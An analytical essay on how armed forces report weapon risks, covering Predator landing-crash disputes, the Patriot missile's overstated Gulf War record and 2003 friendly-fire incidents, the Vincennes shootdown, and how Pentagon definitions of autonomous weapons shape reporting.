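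Some of the press coverage suggested a much larger number. The Defense Daily story began by saying that the lack of automatic landing had contributed to the loss of a third of the fleet "to crash landings", which would mean 65 crash landings instead of ten. The Military.com post mentioned dozens of crashes that the Air Force might have avoided. The Register warned that outlets had reported Young's remarks differently and that his staff had issued corrections. Someone who read only one of these stories could easily have concluded that hand landing was the Predator's main problem.

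Young expected automatic landing and better ground stations together to cut Predator losses by 25 per cent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A quarter of the 65 losses is about 16 aircraft, so roughly a third of the expected benefit came from the ground stations.

Many Predator crashes had nothing to do with landing. In November 2008 a pilot in Afghanistan turned sharply to avoid a no-fly zone and put the aircraft into a spin. It had a missile under only one wing, and there was a strong crosswind. On 20 April 2009, a week before Young spoke, another Predator lost contact with its ground station and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009).

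Young's figure for human error may have made the Air Force's record look better than it was. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Robert Nullmeyer, a psychologist who assisted the Air Force Research Laboratory, found that equipment problems were the main factor in accidents from 1997 to 2006 but that human error caused 83 per cent of more recent ones. An average over the Predator's whole life hides that shift. The errors Nullmeyer described included gaps in knowledge, attention fixed on the wrong thing and poor coordination within the crew. Software that lands the aircraft would prevent some of these errors, but only during the last few minutes of a flight.

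### The Air Force's replies

Air & Space Forces Magazine, which belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, published the service's side of the argument within days, making three main points. First, no automatic landing system was available for the Predator, and the Global Hawk's was too heavy. Second, the Air Force had already reduced accidents by sending crews to the war zone to land the aircraft, which avoided the delay in sending commands by satellite from the United States. Third, the Pentagon had told the service to put as many drones over Iraq and Afghanistan as it could. The Air Force was keeping 35 patrols of Predators and larger Reapers in the air and expected to reach 50 by 2011, two years before the Sky Warrior would be ready for combat.

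The first point was largely correct. GAO reported on 30 July 2009 that the Army had still considered the Sky Warrior's automatic takeoff and landing system immature that May, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missed Opportunity or Just OBE?*. GAO also found that the services had made little progress in merging their programmes, and questioned why the Army should spend nearly $570 million developing an aircraft with "similar capabilities" to the Predator's. So when Young held up the Army as an example, it did not yet have a finished system for the Air Force to copy.

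The Army already used automatic landing on the Shadow, a smaller drone. According to GCN, a radar on the ground tracks a transponder on the aircraft, and a computer sends commands for speed, pitch and roll to keep it on a safe path to the runway. If a gust pushes the aircraft too far off course, the computer breaks off the landing and sends it round to try again. An executive at AAI, which made the Shadow, said it had flown more than 100,000 missions with this system and he could remember very few landing accidents caused by it. He was a supplier speaking from memory, but even a rough count of that size suggests the method worked on a small aircraft.

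The Air Force's second point fits poorly with Buchanan's account that teams in the war zone had handled landings since 2003. If he is right, the satellite delay cannot explain landing accidents after that date. The Military.com post made a similar mistake when it mocked the Air Force for landing its drones from Nevada.

The need for patrols was a better reason to wait, because aircraft being refitted could not fly them. But crashes also took aircraft away from patrols, and Young's complaint was that the Air Force had left automatic landing out of its budget. If a technology is immature, it makes sense to fund its development while postponing its installation across the fleet. Malenic's *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses* reports that about a week after Young spoke, an Air Force officer said the service would eventually put automatic landing on its large drones. By then the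 two sides disagreed mainly about timing and money.

That autumn Brigadier General Guy Walsh, an Air Force commander whose wing operated from Kandahar in Afghanistan, described the difficulty of landing by hand more frankly than the service's defenders had. He told GCN that a Predator pilot typed on a keyboard and saw the world as if through a drinking straw. At the end of a mission, with its fuel nearly gone, the aircraft handled in a crosswind almost like a paper plane, and no other nearby runway faced into the wind. His description helps both sides, since it shows why pilots crashed but wind also makes landing harder for software.

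### Comparing the two accident records

Each service could point to accident figures that favoured it. Young's supporters said the Army lost fewer drones because its software landed them. Air Force officers argued the reverse. General John Jumper, a former head of the Air Force, said it had insisted on pilots because of the Army's experience with drones. Buchanan, drawing on a Pentagon planning document of April 2009, wrote that the Air Force's mishap rate since 1994 was half that of the Army's Hunter drone and less than a tenth that of its Shadow.

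The Shadow landed itself and still had a far worse accident rate than the Predator, so automatic landing did not guarantee a good record. But Jumper's conclusion does not follow, because the Shadow was also smaller and of a different design, and a difference in pilots is only one of several that could explain the gap.

Differences in flight length could also have made the Army's record look worse. Militaries usually count accidents per flight hour, but an aircraft faces the risk of landing once per flight, however long the flight lasts. Buchanan reports that by mid-2008 Army drones of all kinds had flown 375,000 hours in support of 130,000 combat operations, an average of just under three hours each. A Predator could stay up for most of a day. If both types crashed on one landing in a thousand, flights of 2.9 hours would produce about 34 landing crashes per 100,000 hours, and flights of 20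 hours would produce five. The Army's record would look nearly seven times worse even though its landings were equally safe. The Army average includes small hand-launched drones, so the Shadow's flights were probably longer than three hours and the distortion smaller, but the Air Force still needed to correct its comparison for flight length and did not.

A fair test of automatic landing would have compared crashes per thousand landings for the Predator and the Sky Warrior, two versions of the same aircraft. In 2009 the Sky Warrior had flown too little for that comparison. Young's spokesman said that his office had no Army data to compare with the Air Force's, although three weeks earlier the same Office of the Secretary of Defense had issued the planning document that Buchanan cites. Young's criticism of the Air Force's manual landings therefore rested on reasonable engineering judgement,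 but his office had not shown that the Army did better.

Later events did not settle the argument. In September 2009 an Army Shadow crashed into the office of a political party in Mosul, and the Air Force shot down one of its own Reapers over Afghanistan after losing control of it. The Air Force's record improved considerably while its pilots continued to land by hand. In the five years to 2005 it lost about 14 Predators per 100,000 flight hours. By the early 2010s the Predator's lifetime mishap rate, which includes those years, was about 7.6 per 100,000 hours, and the Reaper's was about 4.6. More reliable equipment and more experienced crews probably explain much of the improvement.

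The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018 without fitting automatic landing across the fleet. The Reaper did get it, and crews were using it by about 2021, some 12 years after Young's complaint. The Air Force's *Road to Wings* (2020), a training handbook on Reaper accidents since 2009, notes that most of the Class A mishaps it describes happened in combat operations or during launch and recovery. Those two categories cover much of what a Reaper does, so this doesn't show how many aircraft automatic landing would have saved. But the Air Force evidently still thought its students needed to study accidents near the runway.

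### Whether a rival brings risks to light

In principle, rivalry should help outsiders learn about risks. A rival service has experts who understand the machine and a motive to publicise its faults, and its budget does not depend on the programme. Rivalry also lets people compare methods. The Army and the Air Force landed similar aircraft in different ways, so people could ask which way was safer. That question might never have come up if one service had owned every drone. Springer expected the contest to keep producing "healthy innovation" as well as quarrels.

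The services told the public less than one would expect from this argument. Each pointed to the other's weaknesses and chose measures that favoured itself. The Air Force compared accidents per hour flown, which favours long flights. It also pointed out that about 85 per cent of its drones were in the war zone, while two-thirds of the Army's were at home because the Army kept drones with their units. The Army measured whether a drone stayed with the troops who needed it, and officials at an Army aviation conference said that Air Force surveillance aircraft could not be relied on "in the heat of battle". These claims may all be true, but outsiders could not learn from them how often either service's drones crashed on landing.

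Rival services also have little reason to report faults they share. Both services depended on radio or satellite links that could fail, and an officer who criticised the other service's link failures would have invited questions about those in his own.

The most useful facts came from outside the rivalry. Young worked for the Secretary of Defense, not the Army, and was about to leave his post, so he had less to lose by speaking. GAO disclosed the weakness in the Army's system, although the Air Force's supporters were quick to publicise it. Buchanan's independence helped too, since he criticised his own service's reliance on pilots. The rivals themselves supplied mostly advocacy, but their rivalry gave these findings a wider audience and probably made the Pentagon and Congress more willing to ask questions.

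A rival service's criticism is still worth reading as a lead to investigate. The sensible response to the Air Force's claim about the Shadow, for example, would have been to ask the Army how many landings the aircraft had made and how many had ended in accidents.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In 2026 the Pentagon began to put one office in charge of much of the work that the services had fought over. Usually, the American services train and equip the troops, and 11 combatant commands direct them in operations, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls* explains. Novelly's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a command for robot warfare under a four-star general. Later that month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo making one office the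 "single joint integrator" for all of the Pentagon's unmanned programmes.

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It would be the 12th combatant command, but it would help to buy drones as well as use them. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would have "service-like authorities" and that Hegseth promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

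A one-page memo of 30 November set the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Project Agincourt was to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year. The Pentagon would send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command would begin work by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

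The command's budget is less certain than its timetable. The Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for its drone effort in fiscal year 2027, which Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down as follows:

| Purpose | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
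| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 |
| Staff and institutional systems | 4.3 |

In October Hegseth also said he wanted roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Oliverio cautions that the two sums may not be the same money, but they probably overlap heavily. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) reports that nearly all the new billions for the Pentagon's autonomy group depended on a reconciliation bill. Adding the two figures to get $100 billion would therefore be a mistake. The group had previously received about $226 million.

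In October, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the passage of that bill was in doubt, and senior Senate Democrats later said that it could not pass before the new Congress. It is also unsettled how much of any such money the command would control itself. This uncertainty gives everyone involved a reason to describe the technology as both urgent and ready, as the Pentagon did with Replicator's "proven" drones.

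The services have publicly supported the plan. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that their civilian secretaries appeared with Hegseth at an Army convention on 14 October, where he said that each service would create its own component of the command. Because the secretaries work for Hegseth, their support is weak evidence of what the services think. In 2007, when the Air Force proposed to take over the larger drones, the other services objected before Congress. This time the Army announced its own autonomous warfare command, which *Army’s new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition* (Myers, 2026) describes as a way to speed up buying. The Army may be preparing its part of the joint effort or protecting its share of the work.

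### One owner and its critics

There is a good case for putting drones under a single command. Springer found that, past a certain point, Air Force leaders resisted putting more resources into drones because they thought other missions would suffer. Gates had to replace those leaders before the service changed course. Critics of the military's cyber forces similarly complain that cyber warfare is not the first priority of any service. A command with no fighters or tanks to protect would have less reason to neglect its drones. It could also impose one definition of failure on every programme. A shared definition would have made the Army's and the Air Force's records much easier to compare.

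But a single owner would have fewer knowledgeable critics. If the command chooses one landing system for every service, no service will be able to publicise a comparison with a different one. The command could keep such comparisons possible by using two designs and publishing the results of both, though that would cost more.

Combining the buyer and the user may matter more. Under the usual arrangement, a commander who receives a bad drone can complain about the service that bought it. The Army brigade that listed the faults of the Replicator drones it tested, for example, was criticising drones that someone else had bought. Under the new plan, such a list might go to a superior who had chosen the drone. Engineers could well fix the faults faster, which is the purpose of the plan, but the public would hear less about them. Former defence officials have a broader fear of waste and fraud, according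 to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept. The Intercept described the command's purchasing powers as designed in a way that thwarts oversight, though the plan's details are still unsettled.

Rivalry would continue, because the services would still have crewed aircraft, ships and tanks that compete with drones for money. But critics from those services would know less about the drones than critics from a service that flew similar ones, and they would have more to gain from exaggerating the drones' risks. The command would have a reason to stress how vulnerable the crewed machines are.

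If Congress creates the command by law, it could require the command to report accidents per landing as well as per hour, or to let another body score its tests. If the Pentagon instead sets up the command by delegating powers that the defence secretary already holds, Congress would have to impose such conditions later, through the budget, after the command had started buying drones.

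## Public image and blame after accidents

A military service has to talk about its own weapon after an accident or a first battle, often within hours and before anyone has examined the records. Officials may announce a success before they have checked it, withhold the cause of a failure, or blame the operator or the machine. Any of these can be honest, since first reports are sometimes right, investigators need time, and crews do make mistakes.

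Blaming the operator usually does an armed force less harm than blaming the machine. The force can retrain or reprimand one crew, but a fault in the machine raises doubts about every copy it owns or hopes to buy. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called the result a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure and protects the technology's reputation. Elish developed the idea mainly from civilian accidents, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The term fits only if the operator had little real control over what happened and still took most of the blame. An operator who had good information and enough time to use it may have been at fault.

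### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus, which had left Bandar Abbas for Dubai about seven minutes earlier, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar, displayed them to the crew and guided the missiles, but the captain made the decision to fire.

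Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the incident to reporters the same day. Rear Admiral William Fogarty then led an investigation that compared the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded, and the Pentagon published a censored version of his report that August. The recordings contradicted Crowe's account on four points:

| | Crowe's account, 3 July | Aegis recordings |
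|---|---|---|
| Route | Outside the commercial air corridor | Inside it |
| Altitude | Descending towards the ship | Climbing |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Identification signals | Suggested an F-14 | A civilian code |

Crowe had relied on the ship's reports before anyone had analysed the tapes, so his account was probably an honest mistake. The crew's mistakes seem to have been honest too. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) reports that Representative Les Aspin told a hearing that one operator had pressed the wrong button 23 times while trying to work part of the ship's defences. The operator had reported pressing the right one a few times.

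Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have misled the crew. He was right that the radar had worked. A nearby frigate with less advanced equipment, the USS *Sides*, also tracked the airliner, and the frigate's captain judged that it was no threat.

The conclusion also suited the Navy, which was buying more Aegis ships at around a billion dollars each. A radar that could not tell whether an airliner was climbing would have been a much bigger problem than one confused crew. Clearing Aegis also meant treating the displays as separate from the crew's error. The large screens did not show altitude, so sailors had to watch numbers change on a small one and work out whether the aircraft was rising or falling. Crowe recommended improving the displays, which suggests he thought their design had made the mistake easier to make.

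Explanations that focused on the crew and its screens also left out the decisions that had put the ship where it was. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on television that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters when it fired, which the public version of the report had not disclosed.

Elish's term fits this case poorly. The crew took the blame for the error, but it had real control over the decision to fire, though little time to make it. The Navy punished nobody and later gave the captain a medal for his time in command.

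### The Patriot's falling score

Because Aegis kept recordings, the Pentagon could correct its account of the *Vincennes* in less than seven weeks. The Army had very few recordings of the Patriot missile's first battles, and experts were still arguing about those battles eight years later.

The Army designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to hit short-range ballistic missiles. In January and February 1991 crews in Saudi Arabia and Israel fired it at Iraqi Scuds. Hildreth collected the early official claims about the results, and Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, traced the later ones:

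| Date | Official claim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1991 | General Norman Schwarzkopf: 33 of 33 Scuds destroyed | 100% |
| 15 February 1991 | President George Bush: 41 of 42 intercepted | 98% |
| March 1991 | Army: 45 of 47 intercepted | 96% |
| May 1991 | Army, revised | 69% |
| April 1992 | Army, second study | 59% |

The last figure, 59 per cent, combines rates of 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in Israel. Major General Jay Garner confirmed those rates to Congress "under fire", according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* puts the Army's final overall figure at 52 per cent. The difference probably comes from four engagements in which the Army believed the Patriot had diverted or weakened a warhead without destroying it. With those four counted as successes,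 the total is 26 in 44 engagements, or 59 per cent; otherwise it is 22, or 50 per cent.

The wartime claims had an innocent explanation. A Patriot of that period exploded near its target and sprayed metal pellets, so people on the ground saw a flash whether or not it had done any damage. The control computer then recorded a "probable kill" if the missile had detonated near the Scud's predicted position. But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the pellets were likely to destroy a warhead. Iraq had also lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, and many broke up on the way down. At least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots used in the war were fired at debris or false targets. The House committee blamed the early errors mainly on these misleading signs, the confusion of war and the lack of systematic searches for damage. It thought Bush and Schwarzkopf probably did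 not know their claims were false.

Some officials understood how weak the evidence was. On 25 January Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly warned reporters at the Pentagon that within hours of an attack it was "very, very hard to tell" what had happened. Six days later he told them that the Patriot had hit 33 out of 33 Scuds.

The claims reassured people in Tel Aviv and Riyadh, which was a legitimate aim in wartime, but they also supported budget requests. On 4 February Defense Secretary Dick Cheney used the Scud attacks to argue for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme to defend against ballistic missiles. In April its director told a House committee that it was hard to imagine "a better validation" of the president's plans for the programme than the lessons of the war.

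Confusion is a weaker excuse for the figures the Army published after the fighting. The Patriot programme office led the assessment of its own weapon, with help from Raytheon, the manufacturer. The Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for analysis by April 1992. GAO examined the two main documents behind the Army's estimate of about 70 per cent and told the House committee that they did not support it (Davis, 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*).

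One of the documents was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled largely from telephone calls. In several cases it relied on crews' reports of destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The official responsible said he had never meant it as an analysis of performance. The other relied on one engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and covered about a third of the engagements there, often after the craters had been filled in. When he found no damage, the Army took this as evidence that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead, even where the warhead could have fallen in empty desert.

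The Army withdrew that study and, in the next one, graded its confidence in each result. It claimed high confidence that Patriots had destroyed warheads in only about 11 of the 44 engagements, or 25 per cent. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for only four of those, or about 9 per cent of all engagements. The evidence for the other seven was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. GAO concluded that nobody had collected enough data to know how many Scuds the Patriot had hit, so four is not an estimate of the total.

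The Patriot's worst failure of the war came on 25 February, when a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software fault that made tracking less accurate the longer the computer ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours and was looking in the wrong part of the sky. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing some loss of accuracy. Yet in mid-March an Army general told a House committee that, as far as the service could tell, "about the only problem with the Patriot" was an unreliable generator. He may not have known about the fault. The Pentagon acknowledged the software problem in a report to Congress that July, and in this case it blamed the machine rather than the crew.

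### What the television pictures showed

Television crews had filmed many of the engagements. Lewis and Postol (1993) studied the tapes in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* and found no clear evidence that a Patriot had destroyed any Scud warhead. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already presented early results to Congress, and they caused a bitter dispute.

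The main objection was that ordinary cameras, at 30 frames a second, were too slow. A Scud travelling at two kilometres a second moves about 70 metres between frames, and a Patriot had to explode within roughly 5 to 10 metres of the warhead to have a good chance of destroying it. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who used charts and tapes that Raytheon had prepared, told the House committee that television would always show the Patriot exploding behind the Scud, even after a hit. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported that experts in universities, industry and government thought the tapes could not show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit. GAO had not done its own technical review of the tapes.

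A wide miss can still be recognised, even though Zimmerman's point rules out measuring a near one. Lewis and Postol used the distance the Scud moved between frames as their unit of length. They called an attempt a clear miss only if the explosion first appeared at least three lengths from the Scud. The Scud could have moved at most one length between the explosion and the next frame, so the true miss was at least two lengths. At high altitude that is about 140 metres, at least 14 times the distance at which the pellets were effective.

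Sullivan and colleagues, who began their work on a panel of the American Physical Society, reviewed the method in detail and found the objections "largely wanting". They also showed that the Army and the video analysts could not both be right. The Army's 59 per cent success rate implied 18 failures in the whole war, but Lewis and Postol eventually counted at least 26 failures in the engagements filmed by television crews alone. Sullivan and colleagues then kept only the filmed cases with a flash or extensive damage on the ground. All 19 of these were failures, still one more than the Army's figure allowed. That margin is too small to prove much by itself, but it would be remarkable if nearly all the other 25 engagements had succeeded.

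In *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, Zimmerman and two Raytheon employees replied that the criteria Lewis and Postol used would "virtually guarantee" a finding of failure. The complaint has some merit, because a night-time video shows a wide miss more clearly than it shows a disabled warhead, but it does not explain the wide misses. Sullivan and colleagues had not re-examined the tapes, and the Army's scores for individual Scuds were still secret, so outsiders could not compare the two sets of results case by case. But Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during part of the dispute, and the wartime head of Israel's armed forces both said that Patriots had stopped at most one Scud over Israel. The true success rate was probably far below 59 per cent and may have been close to zero.

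### Success and friendly fire in 2003

After 1991 the Army added recording equipment to the Patriot, as one of its generals explained in Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003). When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, officials again announced a perfect record, saying that Patriots had destroyed all nine Iraqi missiles they engaged. This time the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, largely supported the claim. Using data from other sensors, it judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The review was not fully independent, because an official from the Army's missile-defence office advised the board's task force and gave several of the briefings.

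Critics still objected to the word "perfect". According to *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out that an Army report had listed 23 Iraqi launches. The board answered that only nine missiles had threatened areas the Patriots were there to protect.

The more serious omission was that Patriots had also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. On 24 March the pilot of an American F-16 had fired on a Patriot battery whose radar was tracking the aircraft. On 9 April Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told the Senate that the Patriot's overall performance was "very good". Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that, when senators asked whether people or machines had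 caused the three incidents, he said "I think it may be both". That was a fair answer, as an outline of how the system fires shows:

1. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.
2. The crew checks whether the object is hostile, using the aircraft's identification signals and information from other units.
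3. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.
4. While the missile is in flight, an operator can still abort it.

The air-defence crew shot down the Tornado after their computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. They had less than ten seconds to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The aircraft's identification beacon reportedly could not communicate with the air-defence system.

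John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explained the F/A-18 case in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to "ready" in case a shot was needed. But a subordinate battery was in automatic mode, so the order made it fire. The missile's seeker then searched for the non-existent target and found the F/A-18.

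American Patriots made 11 engagements in the war, two of them against friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives this as a rate of 18 per cent and calls it unacceptable. But 11 engagements are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Pilots need this rate to judge their risk from Patriots, while a Patriot commander needs the 18 per cent figure, which measures how often a launch is a mistake.

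### What the Army withheld

More than three months after the second shootdown, the Army had still not said publicly what caused either one. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported in July 2003 that the Army's Center for Lessons Learned had meanwhile prepared a briefing on known weaknesses. The briefing said that electronic identification of aircraft had "low reliability", as past exercises had shown. It recommended manual operation and said commanders should make every effort to keep batteries from operating on their own.

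The Army had legitimate reasons to wait, because investigators were still working and an enemy could exploit a fault in the identification system. But the briefing shows the Army already knew about some of the weaknesses, although it did not yet know how each had contributed. Pilots and allied air forces needed that information sooner than the public did, and they may have received it privately.

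The Defense Science Board finished its study in June 2004 and published a short summary the following January, keeping the full report classified. The board found that the identification system had "performed very poorly", a problem already seen in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Information did not pass reliably between the Patriot and other air-defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot was also largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

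Hawley traced that trust partly to the publicity of 1991. Engineers had adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded the Patriot, it instructed crews not to use the mode. In 1991 crews needed it against Scuds, which arrived too fast for manual control. Hawley wrote that afterwards the Army was "very full of itself" about the weapon and came to rely on the mode too much. The Army also reduced crews' training and experience.

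If Hawley is right, the exaggerated success rate misled the Army as well as the public, and contributed to the deaths of three airmen 12 years later. The link is plausible but hard to prove, because the need to react quickly to ballistic missiles would have encouraged automation anyway. Hawley also has a stake in this account, because he wrote a 1992 paper warning of such accidents. But an officer on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

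### Who took the blame

The Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unjust. He argued that the board knew the outcome, while the crew had done what the Army had trained it to do and probably never knew for certain that it had fired at an aircraft.

This case is the closest to a moral crumple zone. The director had formal authority over the launchers but did not intend to fire, and a cautious order led to a launch because of the combination of standby and automatic mode. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", because the crew cannot tell when to overrule it. He wrote that the military's requirement for "positive human control" did not prevent this, since officials treated it as met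 even if it meant little more than someone being present at the console.

Yet the operator took only part of the blame. The same board criticised the Army's "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and wrote that the Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". But those criticisms appeared in classified reports, and Hawley did not publish extracts until 2007. In public, Kadish had said that both people and machines might be at fault, and the Defense Science Board's summary focused on equipment and procedures.

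Elish's idea describes some of what happened before the accidents better than what followed them. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers assumed that operators would catch these errors but never tested whether they could. Hawley found that when crews failed in tests, officials usually dismissed the failures as isolated training problems that units could fix later, and that most of these problems went unfixed. This explanation blamed the crews and protected the machine's test record before anyone had died. It was not always wrong, because better training would have helped, but it allowed officials to treat a weakness of the whole system as a temporary shortcoming of the people using it.

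The Army changed the Patriot after 2003. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to approve each shot. This gives commanders the second look they had tried to get by putting launchers on standby. The Army also began teaching crews that the system could be wrong.

Reports on the Patriot changed less. In a 2006 test of software meant to correct the problems found in Iraq, crews in the exercise still shot at friendly aircraft far too often. But the request to release the software to the troops contained what Hawley called the usual "all is well with the system" comments and mostly left out the crews' performance. In 2017, he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

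## Definitions and counting rules

A military can make a risk look smaller by narrowly defining the category it reports. Officials who blamed the Patriot's failed tests on poor training kept those failures off the weapon's record without saying anything false. Suppose an army promises to publish every accident involving an "autonomous truck", which it defines as a truck that nobody can stop by remote control. If a self-driving truck with a remote stop button runs someone over, the army can truthfully report no autonomous truck accidents that year, although most people would have thought the promise covered that truck.

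Such cases are harder to judge than an inflated test score because the definition is usually public, may predate the accident, and may have been adopted for good reasons. A reporting gap arises when officials use a term in its narrow sense with an audience they know will understand it more broadly.

### When a weapon counts as autonomous

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only a single target or specific group that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank is too general.

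Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons said "human operator" and that the new version dropped the word "human". This makes little difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

Under Pentagon policy, a weapon's classification determines how much review it gets. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews, as are some autonomous ones, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming weapons. The 2023 version of the policy also exempted supervised systems that protect unmanned vehicles, provided they target equipment, not people. An analyst told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The deputy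 defense secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

The directive requires realistic trials for both kinds of weapon, so one that avoids these reviews must still be tested. But the label also affects what the Pentagon tells Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and must notify Congress of any waiver. A weapon that officials class as semi-autonomous would presumably not appear in the annual report, however much its software does.

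The wording of Directive 3000.09 may soon change, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Separately, a House draft of the annual defence bill would give the Pentagon a year to revise its policy, and a Senate draft would write much more of the policy into law. An official who now promises that a weapon complies with the directive should therefore say which version.

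Officials sometimes describe the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as stricter than it is. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that senior leaders occasionally say it requires a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. It doesn't. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise by deciding to launch a weapon that then finds its own target. Horowitz's office rewrote the directive, so he knows the text well and has a reason to defend it. He thinks the mistake has slowed the development of autonomous weapons inside the Pentagon. If so, the officials who repeat it are harming their own programmes, which suggests they are confused rather than trying to reassure the public.

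### The British threshold

For several years Britain defined autonomy much more narrowly. The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, a doctrine publication since withdrawn, reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It classed a machine that followed programmed rules to a predictable result as automated. According to Airforce Technology, robotics professor Noel Sharkey argued that the standard for autonomy was so demanding that it was effectively meaningless.

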